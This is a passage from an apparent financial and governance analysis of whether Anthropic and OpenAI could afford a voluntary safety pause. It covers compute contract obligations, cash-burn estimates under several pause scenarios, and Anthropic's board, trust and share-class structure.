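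SpaceX can also use the clause. Musk said SpaceX asked for the short term, and the headline of Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes his reason, "Because We Might Need The Compute Back". SpaceX owns a rival AI developer, so if Anthropic gave notice to pause, SpaceX could train its own models on the same machines, and Anthropic might not get them back when the pause ended.

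However, one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX might therefore accept a lower fee to keep Anthropic from leaving.

### The price of being able to leave

Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on this short-term compute in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

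Anthropic intends to replace this expensive capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. That makes commercial sense, but it replaces contracts that would soon end with ones that last for years. Cape Fear Advisors expect the SpaceX agreements to be the first that Anthropic gives up. If they are right, by 2028 Anthropic may have lower costs per computer, a larger total bill and no large contract it can cancel on 90 days' notice.

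A company that wanted to be able to afford a pause could keep paying for short contracts as a form of insurance. Investors might object, given the third-quarter loss.

### Putting off payment

Anthropic has one large arrangement that would let it delay payments without breaking a contract. Broadcom has agreed to accept notes, which are promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion of the rent on the chips it leases to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, rising to 13% during what the agreement calls a breach period. Interest compounds quarterly, so $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.09 billion after a year at 9%. The notes could help Anthropic through a short pause but would leave it owing more.

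Other finance from suppliers is a less dependable reserve, because it depends on growth that a pause would interrupt. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by December 2030 if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months meets certain targets. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them. A brief pause might not affect this funding, because revenue measured over 12 months keeps rising for a while after monthly sales stop growing. A long pause could well cause Anthropic to miss a target, and Google may then postpone the money. Amazon's further $15 billion arrives in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, which it might not reach if it were cutting back.

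### What OpenAI owes

OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so outsiders have to work out its obligations from company announcements and suppliers' accounts. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts at face value, and $671.5 billion for Anthropic on the same basis. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of OpenAI's total and Microsoft for $250 billion. AIStockWire puts the two labs' combined contracts with Amazon at $248 billion, and subtracting Anthropic's share leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

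Those three contracts make up $688 billion, or 94% of OpenAI's total, and the published documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel them. AIStockWire notes that this doesn't mean they are cancellable. The remaining $42.4 billion, with the cloud company CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras, is partly cancellable. If two-thirds of OpenAI's total were firm, roughly the same share as AIStockWire counts for Anthropic, OpenAI would owe about $480 billion even if it didn't use the compute. But nobody outside the companies can check that assumption. OpenAI may have more room to pause than Anthropic, or much less, and it shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt while the terms are undisclosed.

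OpenAI's spending plans are easier to cut than its contracts, since it can abandon the part it has not signed for without owing anyone. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in a July presentation. The February figure looked like a retreat from the more than $1 trillion of infrastructure deals OpenAI had signed by late 2025, though the two may cover different periods.

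The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in, an improvement on its earlier forecast. A company with such a plan still needs investors or lenders to keep supplying money even when everything goes well, and it would need them more during a pause.

Compute Forecast, a weak source, reports in *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* that OpenAI has also been moving from its Stargate construction program towards leasing from cloud companies. If this is right, OpenAI would have less to build, but a long lease can be as hard to get out of as a mortgage.

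### Whether suppliers bend

The big changes to OpenAI's deals in 2026 may look like evidence that compute contracts are easy to renegotiate. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but by early 2026 this had become a $30 billion share purchase (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). In August, Nvidia cut a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data center project in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, 2026).

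In both cases, however, Nvidia reduced what it was offering OpenAI and did not forgive anything OpenAI owed. A letter of intent usually doesn't bind anyone to the full sum, and the guarantee was still a proposal. The changes show that announced deals can shrink before they become firm. They also suggest that a lab's partners may become more cautious just when it needs their support.

Anthropic's contracts have also changed, almost always upwards. Between the September draft and the November amendment, its minimum with Google rose by $10.2 billion and its minimum with Microsoft by $13.5 billion. The Google minimum rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the first two public filings. Suppliers are clearly willing to reopen a contract when the customer wants more, but none of these cases shows a supplier letting a lab pay less than a firm minimum.

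Amazon, Google and Microsoft might still agree to postpone payments. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, notes that all three own shares in Anthropic and sell its models to their own cloud customers. Amazon alone recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in one quarter. If a pause bankrupted Anthropic, the companies would lose money on their shares and sales as well as their contracts, so postponing a payment could cost them less.

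Whether suppliers would release a lab from its contracts would depend largely on whether they could rent the machines to someone else. While compute is scarce, Google would have little reason to refuse to take back part of Anthropic's capacity, because it could sell it to another customer, perhaps at a higher price. If several large labs cut back together, there would be fewer buyers, and suppliers would hold the labs to their contracted minimums. A joint pause would therefore make it easier for a lab to keep its own customers but could make it harder to escape its contracts.

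The shares these suppliers hold in Anthropic mostly carry no vote, but a supplier that agreed to wait for its money could ask for something in return. An obvious request would be an end date for the pause.

### Companies that pay from other businesses

Google and Meta are in a different position. Meta has $65.2 billion of signed contracts on AIStockWire's list, less than a tenth of the total for either OpenAI or Anthropic. It earns most of its money from advertising, which a pause in training new models would barely affect for some time. The list understates Meta's AI spending because it leaves out data centers that companies build for themselves. But money already spent on those data centers is gone whether or not Meta pauses, and Meta no longer owes it to an outside supplier.

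Google owns data centers, designs its own AI chips and has large businesses in search and cloud computing. If Google DeepMind stopped training, Google could use the machines for other products or rent them out. It would also keep collecting Anthropic's minimum payments. Google could not plausibly claim that its compute bills left it unable to pause. It has shareholders who would dislike a pause, as does every listed company.

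Microsoft shows how a rich customer leaves compute deals. *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, describes Microsoft reconsidering the more than $80 billion it had promised to outside cloud companies. Microsoft declined to renew a 2023 lease on Oracle servers because the chips were too old. It dropped an expansion in Texas worth tens of billions of dollars but kept to its existing contracts there, and it withdrew from a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia. In Britain, it cancelled a deal of about $3 billion with Nscale after grid connection delays pushed the expected power supply into the 2030s.

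In these cases, the report describes Microsoft letting agreements expire, declining to sign new ones, or leaving when a project fell years behind. It doesn't describe Microsoft ending a working contract early. Anthropic can do much the same. Microsoft's main advantage is that it can comfortably keep paying for capacity it no longer wants.

### Whether a safety pause would excuse a lab from paying

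People who think pause pledges are affordable sometimes reply that compute contracts are more flexible than their headline values suggest. This is true of contracts that a lab has not yet signed, and of some that it has. For Anthropic, the exits look like this:

| Way out | Who controls it | Value in a pause the lab chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice to SpaceX | Anthropic, from January and March 2027 | Ends about $3.1 billion a month, after the notice period |
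| Dropping late Microsoft capacity | Anthropic, once Microsoft fails to deliver | Useful only if Microsoft happens to be late |
| Ending the Google, Amazon or Microsoft contract for a serious breach | Anthropic, if the supplier does not fix the breach | None while the supplier performs |
| Suppliers failing to secure money, sites or permits | Mostly the suppliers, their lenders and governments | Very little before October 2027 |
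| Paying Broadcom with notes | Anthropic, within the terms of the agreement | Delays up to $42 billion, with interest |
| Renegotiating a minimum | The supplier has to agree | Unknown |

Only the SpaceX notice lets Anthropic end a large bill simply because it has decided to stop.

A safety pause probably would not excuse Anthropic from paying. Contracts often excuse a company when an event outside its control, such as a war or an earthquake, prevents it from doing what it promised, but a lab that pauses under its own policy has chosen to do so and can still send the money. US law can also release a company when something happens that both sides had assumed would not. Anthropic would struggle to make that argument because it has been publishing conditions for a pause since 2023.

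A government order would give the lab a better argument for cancelling its compute contracts than a voluntary pause would, though probably not a winning one. An order to stop training would not prevent the lab from paying for computers or using them to serve customers. Even if the lab were ordered to withdraw every model, the supplier could still reply that the machines were ready and that the lab had agreed to pay for them whether or not it used them.

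The full contracts could contain more generous terms. Zinner writes that the Google and Amazon minimums are subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions", which Anthropic has not spelled out. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits in the October filing includes the Broadcom chip lease and several financing agreements, with large parts blacked out, but no cloud contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Those contracts could include a safety clause, although Anthropic would have good reason to mention it. Until someone produces such a clause, an assessor should assume that Anthropic would owe its firm commitments in full throughout a pause.

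## Calculating what a pause would cost

Anthropic would still owe most of its compute bill during a pause, and would have to pay it from its savings and from sales of whatever models it still offered. Its share filings give enough detail to estimate how long that money would last. The tables marked "own calculation" use simple arithmetic on the published figures and are not Anthropic's forecasts.

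### The inputs

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches technology firms, supports the report that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale. It lists $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, for a total of $131.9 billion.

The share sale nearly doubled this. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. The public offering raised more than the $81.3 billion first reported because the underwriters bought extra shares. Subtracting a guessed 1% for fees, which neither sum accounts for, leaves about $116 billion, so the example starts with $248 billion.

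Anthropic's running costs other than compute can be estimated from its adjusted operating margin, which was 15% in the third quarter of 2026. This measure leaves out donations and staff pay made in shares, since neither uses cash. On revenue of $16,956 million, that margin implies costs of about $14.4 billion. Subtracting $9,863 million for compute and infrastructure leaves about $4.5 billion a quarter, or $18 billion a year, for salaries, marketing and everything else. By this method, Anthropic took in $2.5 billion more than it spent that quarter. The published cash flow figures imply about $2.7 billion, so the method seems roughly right.

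| Input | Amount ($ billion) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 248 | Sacra and Anthropic, less 1% of the new money for fees |
| Revenue before the pause | 17.0 a quarter | Rijo |
| Compute bill, first 12 months | 70.7 | EconoTimes |
| Compute bill from October 2027 | 117 a year | Average from EconoTimes' figures |
| Other running costs | 18 a year | Worked out from the adjusted margin |

The example also rests on these assumptions:

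- The pause starts on 1 October 2026, to match the published 12-month bill, with the November money already in the bank. A start in January 2027 would add up to $12 billion to the cost of a year, because the payments are rising.
- The $70.7 billion pays for all the compute Anthropic uses, and the company gives SpaceX notice as early as it can.
- In a training pause, revenue stays level for 90 days, because Anthropic's newest model is already on sale. It then falls by 10% each quarter as rivals improve.
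- In a release pause, revenue falls by 10% a quarter from the start, because a rival may already sell something as good as the model Anthropic is holding back.
- In a full deployment halt, revenue is zero.
- Anthropic cuts no staff, borrows nothing and earns no interest on its savings. Interest at 4% would bring in about $9 billion during a year's training pause, so this errs on the side of caution.

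The 10% figure is a guess, and the most doubtful of these assumptions.

### A pause starting now

In a year-long training pause, Anthropic would take in about $58 billion in revenue (17.0 + 15.3 + 13.7 + 12.4) and spend about $89 billion (70.7 + 18.2), so it would use $31 billion of its savings. The other results are calculated the same way, counting 90 days as a quarter of a year. The last column assumes the stop continues and that the compute bill rises to $117 billion a year after 12 months.

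| Own calculation | Cash burned in 90 days ($ billion) | Cash burned in one year ($ billion) | Months until cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | 5 | 31 | 37 |
| Release pause | 7 | 36 | 36 |
| Full deployment halt | 22 | 89 | 26 |

Sharma wants finance chiefs to estimate, before a launch, what a 90-day delay would cost. For Anthropic, a training pause of that length would use about 2% of its savings, a release pause about 3%, and a full halt only 9%.

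Anthropic would burn $31 billion in a year's training pause, mostly because its compute bill is about to grow from roughly $39 billion a year to $71 billion. Even if it lost no customers and its sales stayed level, it would burn $21 billion. It would face the same $21 billion shortfall if it kept training and its sales stopped growing for some other reason.

A short full halt would cost more than the table shows, because customers who lost access to Claude would have to move to another model and some would stay there. If half of the revenue came back after 90 days, Anthropic would burn about $63 billion over the year, nearly three times the cost of the halt itself.

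Anthropic could also withdraw only its newest models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that models released in the six months to 30 September earned more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. If half of that revenue moved to older Claude models and the rest disappeared, Anthropic would burn about $48 billion in a year. That is about one and a half times as much cash as a training pause would use, and a little over half as much as a full halt would.

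Selling shares made all of these stops easier to survive. Without the money raised in November, Anthropic would have run out of cash after about 16 months of a full halt instead of 26.

### A pause in 2029

The average bill from October 2027 to December 2030 is about two-thirds higher than the bill for the coming year. Whether a pause in 2029 would be harder to afford depends on how much Anthropic sells by then.

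If sales doubled by January 2029, to about $136 billion a year, they would almost exactly cover the average compute bill and today's other costs. Anthropic would have about $219 billion left when the pause began if sales rose steadily to that level. If sales instead stayed at their 2026 level, it would have about $142 billion left, even without an earlier pause.

| Own calculation, stop starting in January 2029 | Cash burned in 90 days ($ billion) | Cash burned in one year ($ billion) | Months until cash runs out |
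|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause, sales doubled | 0 | 19 | More than 36 |
| Release pause, sales doubled | 3 | 30 | More than 36 |
| Full halt, sales doubled | 34 | 135 | 19 |
| Training pause, sales flat | 17 | 77 | 20 |
| Release pause, sales flat | 19 | 83 | 19 |
| Full halt, sales flat | 34 | 135 | 13 |

A year's training pause in 2029 would use less cash than one starting now if sales double, even though the bill would be larger, but more than twice as much if sales stay flat. A lab with flat sales would be in trouble even without a pause, though a pause would bring that trouble sooner.

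The doubled case makes Anthropic's finances look stronger than they would be, because a company twice the size would have higher staff and marketing costs and would probably have signed more compute contracts. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its compute spending. However, some of the conditional payments may never fall due.

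### Using idle training machines to serve customers

The example assumes that machines freed by a training pause bring in no revenue. Anthropic could instead use them to run its finished models for customers. This would not help much in a release pause, because continued training keeps the machines busy.

Kahn reports in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The research figure can't be for compute alone, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months at $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay. If all of the $2.4 billion for serving customers went on compute, about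 $6.5 billion of the $8.945 billion, or nearly three-quarters, was left for research and other uses such as free accounts.

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in those six months, or about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, it could earn back the $31 billion lost in a year-long training pause by using $4.5 billion worth of that capacity, about 6% of its annual compute bill, to serve customers.

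The third quarter suggests a much lower rate. Anthropic's compute expense rose by $4.3 billion from the previous quarter and its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar of compute. Earning $31 billion at that rate would take machines costing $24 billion a year, about a third of the bill. This may understate the rate, because some of the new machines probably went to research and many were expensive short-term rentals.

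Anthropic could also save on rentals during a pause by using idle research machines in place of some short-term capacity. It spent $5.0 billion on that capacity in the third quarter, about as much cash as a 90-day training pause would burn. But much of the capacity probably comes from SpaceX, whose contracts require 90 days' notice, so most of the saving would come after a 90-day pause had ended. The one-year figures already include this saving because they assume that Anthropic gives notice.

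#### Whether the chips are suitable

Most of the machines could probably do the work. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD, so its engineers have already adapted Claude to all four.

Training machines also have very fast links between chips, which inference needs less. A lab would not normally pay for those links just to answer users' queries. During a pause, though, it would already be paying for them, so running inference on these machines inefficiently would be better than leaving them idle.

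#### Whether enough customers are waiting

Anthropic told investors that it has consistently worked in conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute". If that is still true, the company could immediately sell some of the capacity freed by a pause.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter even though it added a lot of capacity, which gives some reason for doubt. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others, while Williams raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. Either would limit what a paused lab could sell. Anthropic could attract more use by lowering prices, but it estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra.

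Anthropic therefore shouldn't count on earning $6.80 for each dollar of compute it moves to customers. If it earned $1.25 instead, moving a tenth of its compute would reduce the cash it burned during a year-long training pause from $31 billion to $22 billion.

#### How quickly the models age

Models less than about six months old earned most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but a training pause longer than that would not necessarily lose the company most of its revenue. Customers moved to those models partly because Anthropic had released them, and without new releases many would have kept using the older ones. The number who left would depend on what rivals offered during the pause.

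The third quarter is the best available test, though a mild one, of the assumption that revenue would hold for the first 90 days of a training pause. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's models were relatively weak that summer, yet its revenue still rose by 47%. This suggests that a lab can fall somewhat behind for three months without its sales shrinking, but it doesn't show what would happen in the ninth month of a pause.

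### How freely customers can leave

Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges, according to Sacra. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, less than two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter rate. By contrast, its firm contracts with Google and Amazon last until 2033 and 2036.

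Customers can also switch providers fairly easily. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If all five left on the first day of a year-long training pause, Anthropic would burn about $45 billion that year instead of $31 billion, but it could still pay its bills.

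Announcing a pause might drive some customers away before any rival had a better model, because a business choosing a supplier for the next three years cares about future models as well as today's. Anthropic might reassure such customers by saying how long the pause was likely to last, but a pause that ends only when a safeguard works has no fixed end date.

Anthropic's customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then. Their spending can't keep growing at that rate, but the increase suggests that many businesses have built Claude deeply into their work. Replacing it would take testing and engineering time.

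Kahn reports that Anthropic has also been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments in return for lower prices. These contracts make a training pause or a release pause easier to afford, because customers must keep paying. They would help much less in a full halt, when Anthropic would have nothing to deliver.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the effect on a year's training pause.

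| Own calculation: what changes | Cash burned in one year ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 |
| Revenue starts at $80 billion a year, Sacra's estimate for October | 20 |
| No customers leave | 21 |
| A tenth of compute moves to paying users, at $1.25 per dollar | 22 |
| All conditional payments due that year lapse | 26 |
| Other running costs are a fifth higher | 34 |
| Revenue falls by 25% a quarter after the first, instead of 10% | 43 |
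| The compute bill is $117 billion | 77 |
| Revenue stops completely, as in a full halt | 89 |

The result depends most on how much revenue Anthropic keeps during the pause, which depends first on whether it continues to sell its existing models. The year of the pause matters next most, because it determines the size of the bill. The guess about how fast customers would leave changes the result by $10 billion or $12 billion in either direction. Nothing in the table would use up $248 billion in a year, so a pause of 12 months or less, starting now, would not by itself make Anthropic unable to pay.

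The revenue Anthropic would give up by pausing is much less certain, because it depends on the sales it would otherwise have made. Cape Fear Advisors set out two paths for Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters after September. If growth keeps slowing as it did in the third quarter, revenue comes to $81.7 billion. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it comes to $193.6 billion. With a year's training pause, revenue would be $58 billion, so the lost sales would be between $23 billion and $135 billion.

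Anthropic probably can't reach the higher figure, because even with the SpaceX machines it would have to earn about $2.30 for every dollar of compute, compared with $1.72 in the third quarter. The size of the range still matters for judging a pledge, because executives who expect very fast growth will estimate the cost of a pause as several times higher than executives who expect a slowdown will, even when they agree about every bill.

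### What the cash figures leave out

A training pause would also set Anthropic back against its rivals in building better models. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to those rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. A training pause would interrupt that work. If AI progress is about to double in speed, as Anthropic's November determination implies, rivals could make as much progress in 90 days as they used to make in six months.

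A pause could cost shareholders far more than the company would spend during it. The IPO valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Cape Fear Advisors estimate that 62% to 69% of that value was for growth that had not yet appeared in revenue. If a pause persuaded investors to expect half as much growth, the company would lose about a third of its value, or roughly $500 billion, which is 16 times the cash burned in a year-long training pause.

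This loss would affect the people who decide whether to pause, though it would not use up Anthropic's cash. A fall of a third would cost employees about $75 billion, based on NPR's estimate of their holdings. Staff might then ask for more of their pay in cash. The third-quarter accounts imply that Anthropic paid them about $1.1 billion in shares that quarter, so replacing all of it with cash would add about $4 billion a year. The company could easily afford that, but it might still lose people who had joined for the growth.

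A pause could also make it harder to raise money. The example leaves out Anthropic's $14.8 billion of unused bank credit, which would pay for less than two months of a full halt, and the conditional financing from Google and Amazon. Google's part of that financing may have shrunk. Zinner reports that the $20 billion available would fall by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the public offering, and Google was among the buyers in November.

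Anthropic arranges its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Global Data Center Hub, so the effect of a pause on compute would appear later. If a pause in 2027 made suppliers or lenders unwilling to sign new contracts, Anthropic might be short of capacity in 2028, after training had resumed. Its existing contracts would reduce any shortage, since they already provide for large increases.

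### Which pauses the obligations make hard

A sensible company would end a pause before it ran out of money. If Anthropic decided to keep at least $135 billion in savings, about one year of its later costs, it could continue a training pause for 22 months, a release pause for 21 months or a full halt for 14 months, on the assumptions above.

The obligations therefore do not make a 90-day pause in training or releases hard to afford in 2027. A year-long pause would be expensive but manageable. If Anthropic refused either pause and blamed its compute bills, that explanation would be inconsistent with its own accounts. It could argue more plausibly that it did not want to lose customers, grow more slowly or fall behind rivals.

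The obligations make a large difference in a full halt. Anthropic could survive 90 days without revenue, but it would return with fewer customers and a bill that was still rising. After a year, it would have spent more than a third of its savings and might never earn enough to pay for its reserved capacity. A promise to withdraw every model for as long as necessary is therefore much harder to believe than a promise to stop training for a few months.

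By 2029, even a training pause could be hard to afford if sales had not grown. A lab without Anthropic's savings could reach that point sooner. Under its July plan, OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in, even without a pause. It has not published the figures needed to repeat this calculation.

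## Checking who can order a pause and who can overrule it

Anthropic can afford a training pause of several months, so the credibility of its pledge also depends on who could order one. Defenders of the pledges sometimes answer the debt argument by pointing to the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies designed their boards to weigh safety against profit, and such a board can stop the lab regardless of what it owes.

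Legally, Anthropic's suppliers have no vote on whether it trains a model, and its directors may accept large losses for the sake of safety. But the directors can use that authority only if they learn of a danger in time, agree on what to do, and get the staff to go along.

### How Anthropic decides whether to continue

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a Risk Report is adequate and what it means for "any downstream deployment or development plans". They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei could therefore order a pause with only the officer's agreement.

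The officer also has an apparent veto, because the role includes approving individual decisions to develop or deploy a model, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The officer is an employee and may have to refuse a request from their boss. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan in October 2024. As a co-founder, he is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but he also owns a lot of Anthropic stock.

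The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with rivals. Suppose Anthropic's staff find that a new model could help a skilled team make a biological weapon, but argue that releasing it would add little danger because two competitors already sell something similar. The executives would need both approvals. If they argued instead that Anthropic's own safeguards keep the risk low, they could go ahead and tell the board afterwards. The executives choose which argument to make, and the policy doesn't define how heavily it must rely on the comparison for the rule to apply.

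The approval could also come late, because Anthropic may start using a model internally between two Risk Reports and review that decision in the later one. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. The board can also amend the policy, including the approval rule, after consulting the trust. The trustees could object to losing their veto, but under the policy they could not block the change.

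The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee releases. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Narasimhan's industry routinely holds back products after a bad safety test.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of stock. The table combines the descriptions in the company's share filing with those in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

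| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
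| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The trust fills four of the seven seats on the board, and the percentages for Class A and Class F do not apply to those seats. The general vote fills the other three and decides ordinary shareholder proposals, and the founders win it whenever they agree with each other.

Suppliers have a large financial interest but almost no vote. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that after the share sale Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N. Suppliers could still pressure a paused lab through their contracts, for example by withholding finance that depends on growth. Zinner adds that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them.

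### What the trust can do

Anthropic's trust can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals, but it has no general veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust's power more broadly, as the ability to block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They mostly work through the directors they choose.

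To force a pause that Amodei opposed, the trustees would have to go through several steps:

1. They learn of the danger from a briefing, a Risk Report or an outside review, which they have the right to request.
2. They persuade the directors they elected to vote for a pause.
3. If those directors refuse, the trustees replace them.
4. The board tells Amodei to pause and dismisses him if he won't.

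The board can take the last step because it selects and oversees the chief executive, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. But the whole sequence could easily take weeks, while a release takes a day. It suits a long dispute about the company's direction better than an urgent decision about one model.

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also less secure than it appears, because the trust needs additional approval to fill one of the four. Without that approval, it would have three directors, the same number as the general vote elects.

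The board was in this position in early October 2026, though for a different reason. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving the trust with three of the six directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke any tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the three trust directors had voted for a pause and the others against it, Amodei would have decided. Anthropic has since adopted a new charter for its listing, so an assessor should check whether the seat is still empty and whether the chief executive can still break ties.

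Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, so the notice gives management a chance to object, but not a veto. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

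The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four made a career in AI research, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers to tell them whether a safeguard worked. But they have reputations of their own and no financial stake in the company, which should make it easier for them to refuse the founders.

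### What the founders' share protects

The single Class F share protects the founders from investors. If Amodei paused training and the stock fell by half, shareholders could not vote him off the board as long as the founders stayed united. New share issues don't reduce the 50.1%, so raising money during a pause would not weaken this protection. A founder-led pause is therefore more credible at Anthropic than at a company whose shareholders could replace the directors. However, the founders cannot order or prevent a pause by themselves, because the share does not let them elect a majority of the board.

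The protection weakens if the founders disagree. When most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, so outside investors could decide the result. Amodei has extra influence over that split because two charities have irrevocably given him the right to vote their shares, according to Rijo.

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at Anthropic has stayed below three for 90 days. The company's board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that hostile investors would need more than one election to replace it.

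### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust controls the board only as long as those two groups accept it.

Before Anthropic's share filing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026 loops looked for such a power in the company's charter and found none. Under the charter, Anthropic could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. Loops therefore inferred that any way to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.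 Anthropic published the agreement with its share filing later that month.

Class E stock probably gives employees their say. It has no financial value, the co-founders don't receive it, and Popular AI describes it as carrying votes on "specified protections". A company would have little reason to create such stock unless it wanted some changes to require the employees' consent. Such a requirement would help the trust as well as threaten it, because the founders could not weaken the trust without the employees' support.

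The claim is therefore plausible, but "overrule" may suggest something quicker than a shareholder vote. The vote would change the trust's powers rather than reverse a particular decision. The founders would have to propose the change and persuade thousands of employees, some of whom would surely talk to the press. That would be a clumsy way to end a two-month pause, but it would seriously threaten a pause with no end date, and trustees who knew this might hesitate to support one.

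How serious this is depends on the majority required and on whether voters could replace the trustees or only amend their powers. An assessor should look for these terms in the charter and the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as exhibits 3.3 and 99.1.

Employees could vote either way, because many of them care about safety but also own ordinary shares. Rijo reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E stock. People who leave for a rival lab in protest therefore also lose their vote on the trust.

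### What public benefit law permits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its charter's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this legal form as the company's first step and the trust as its main innovation.

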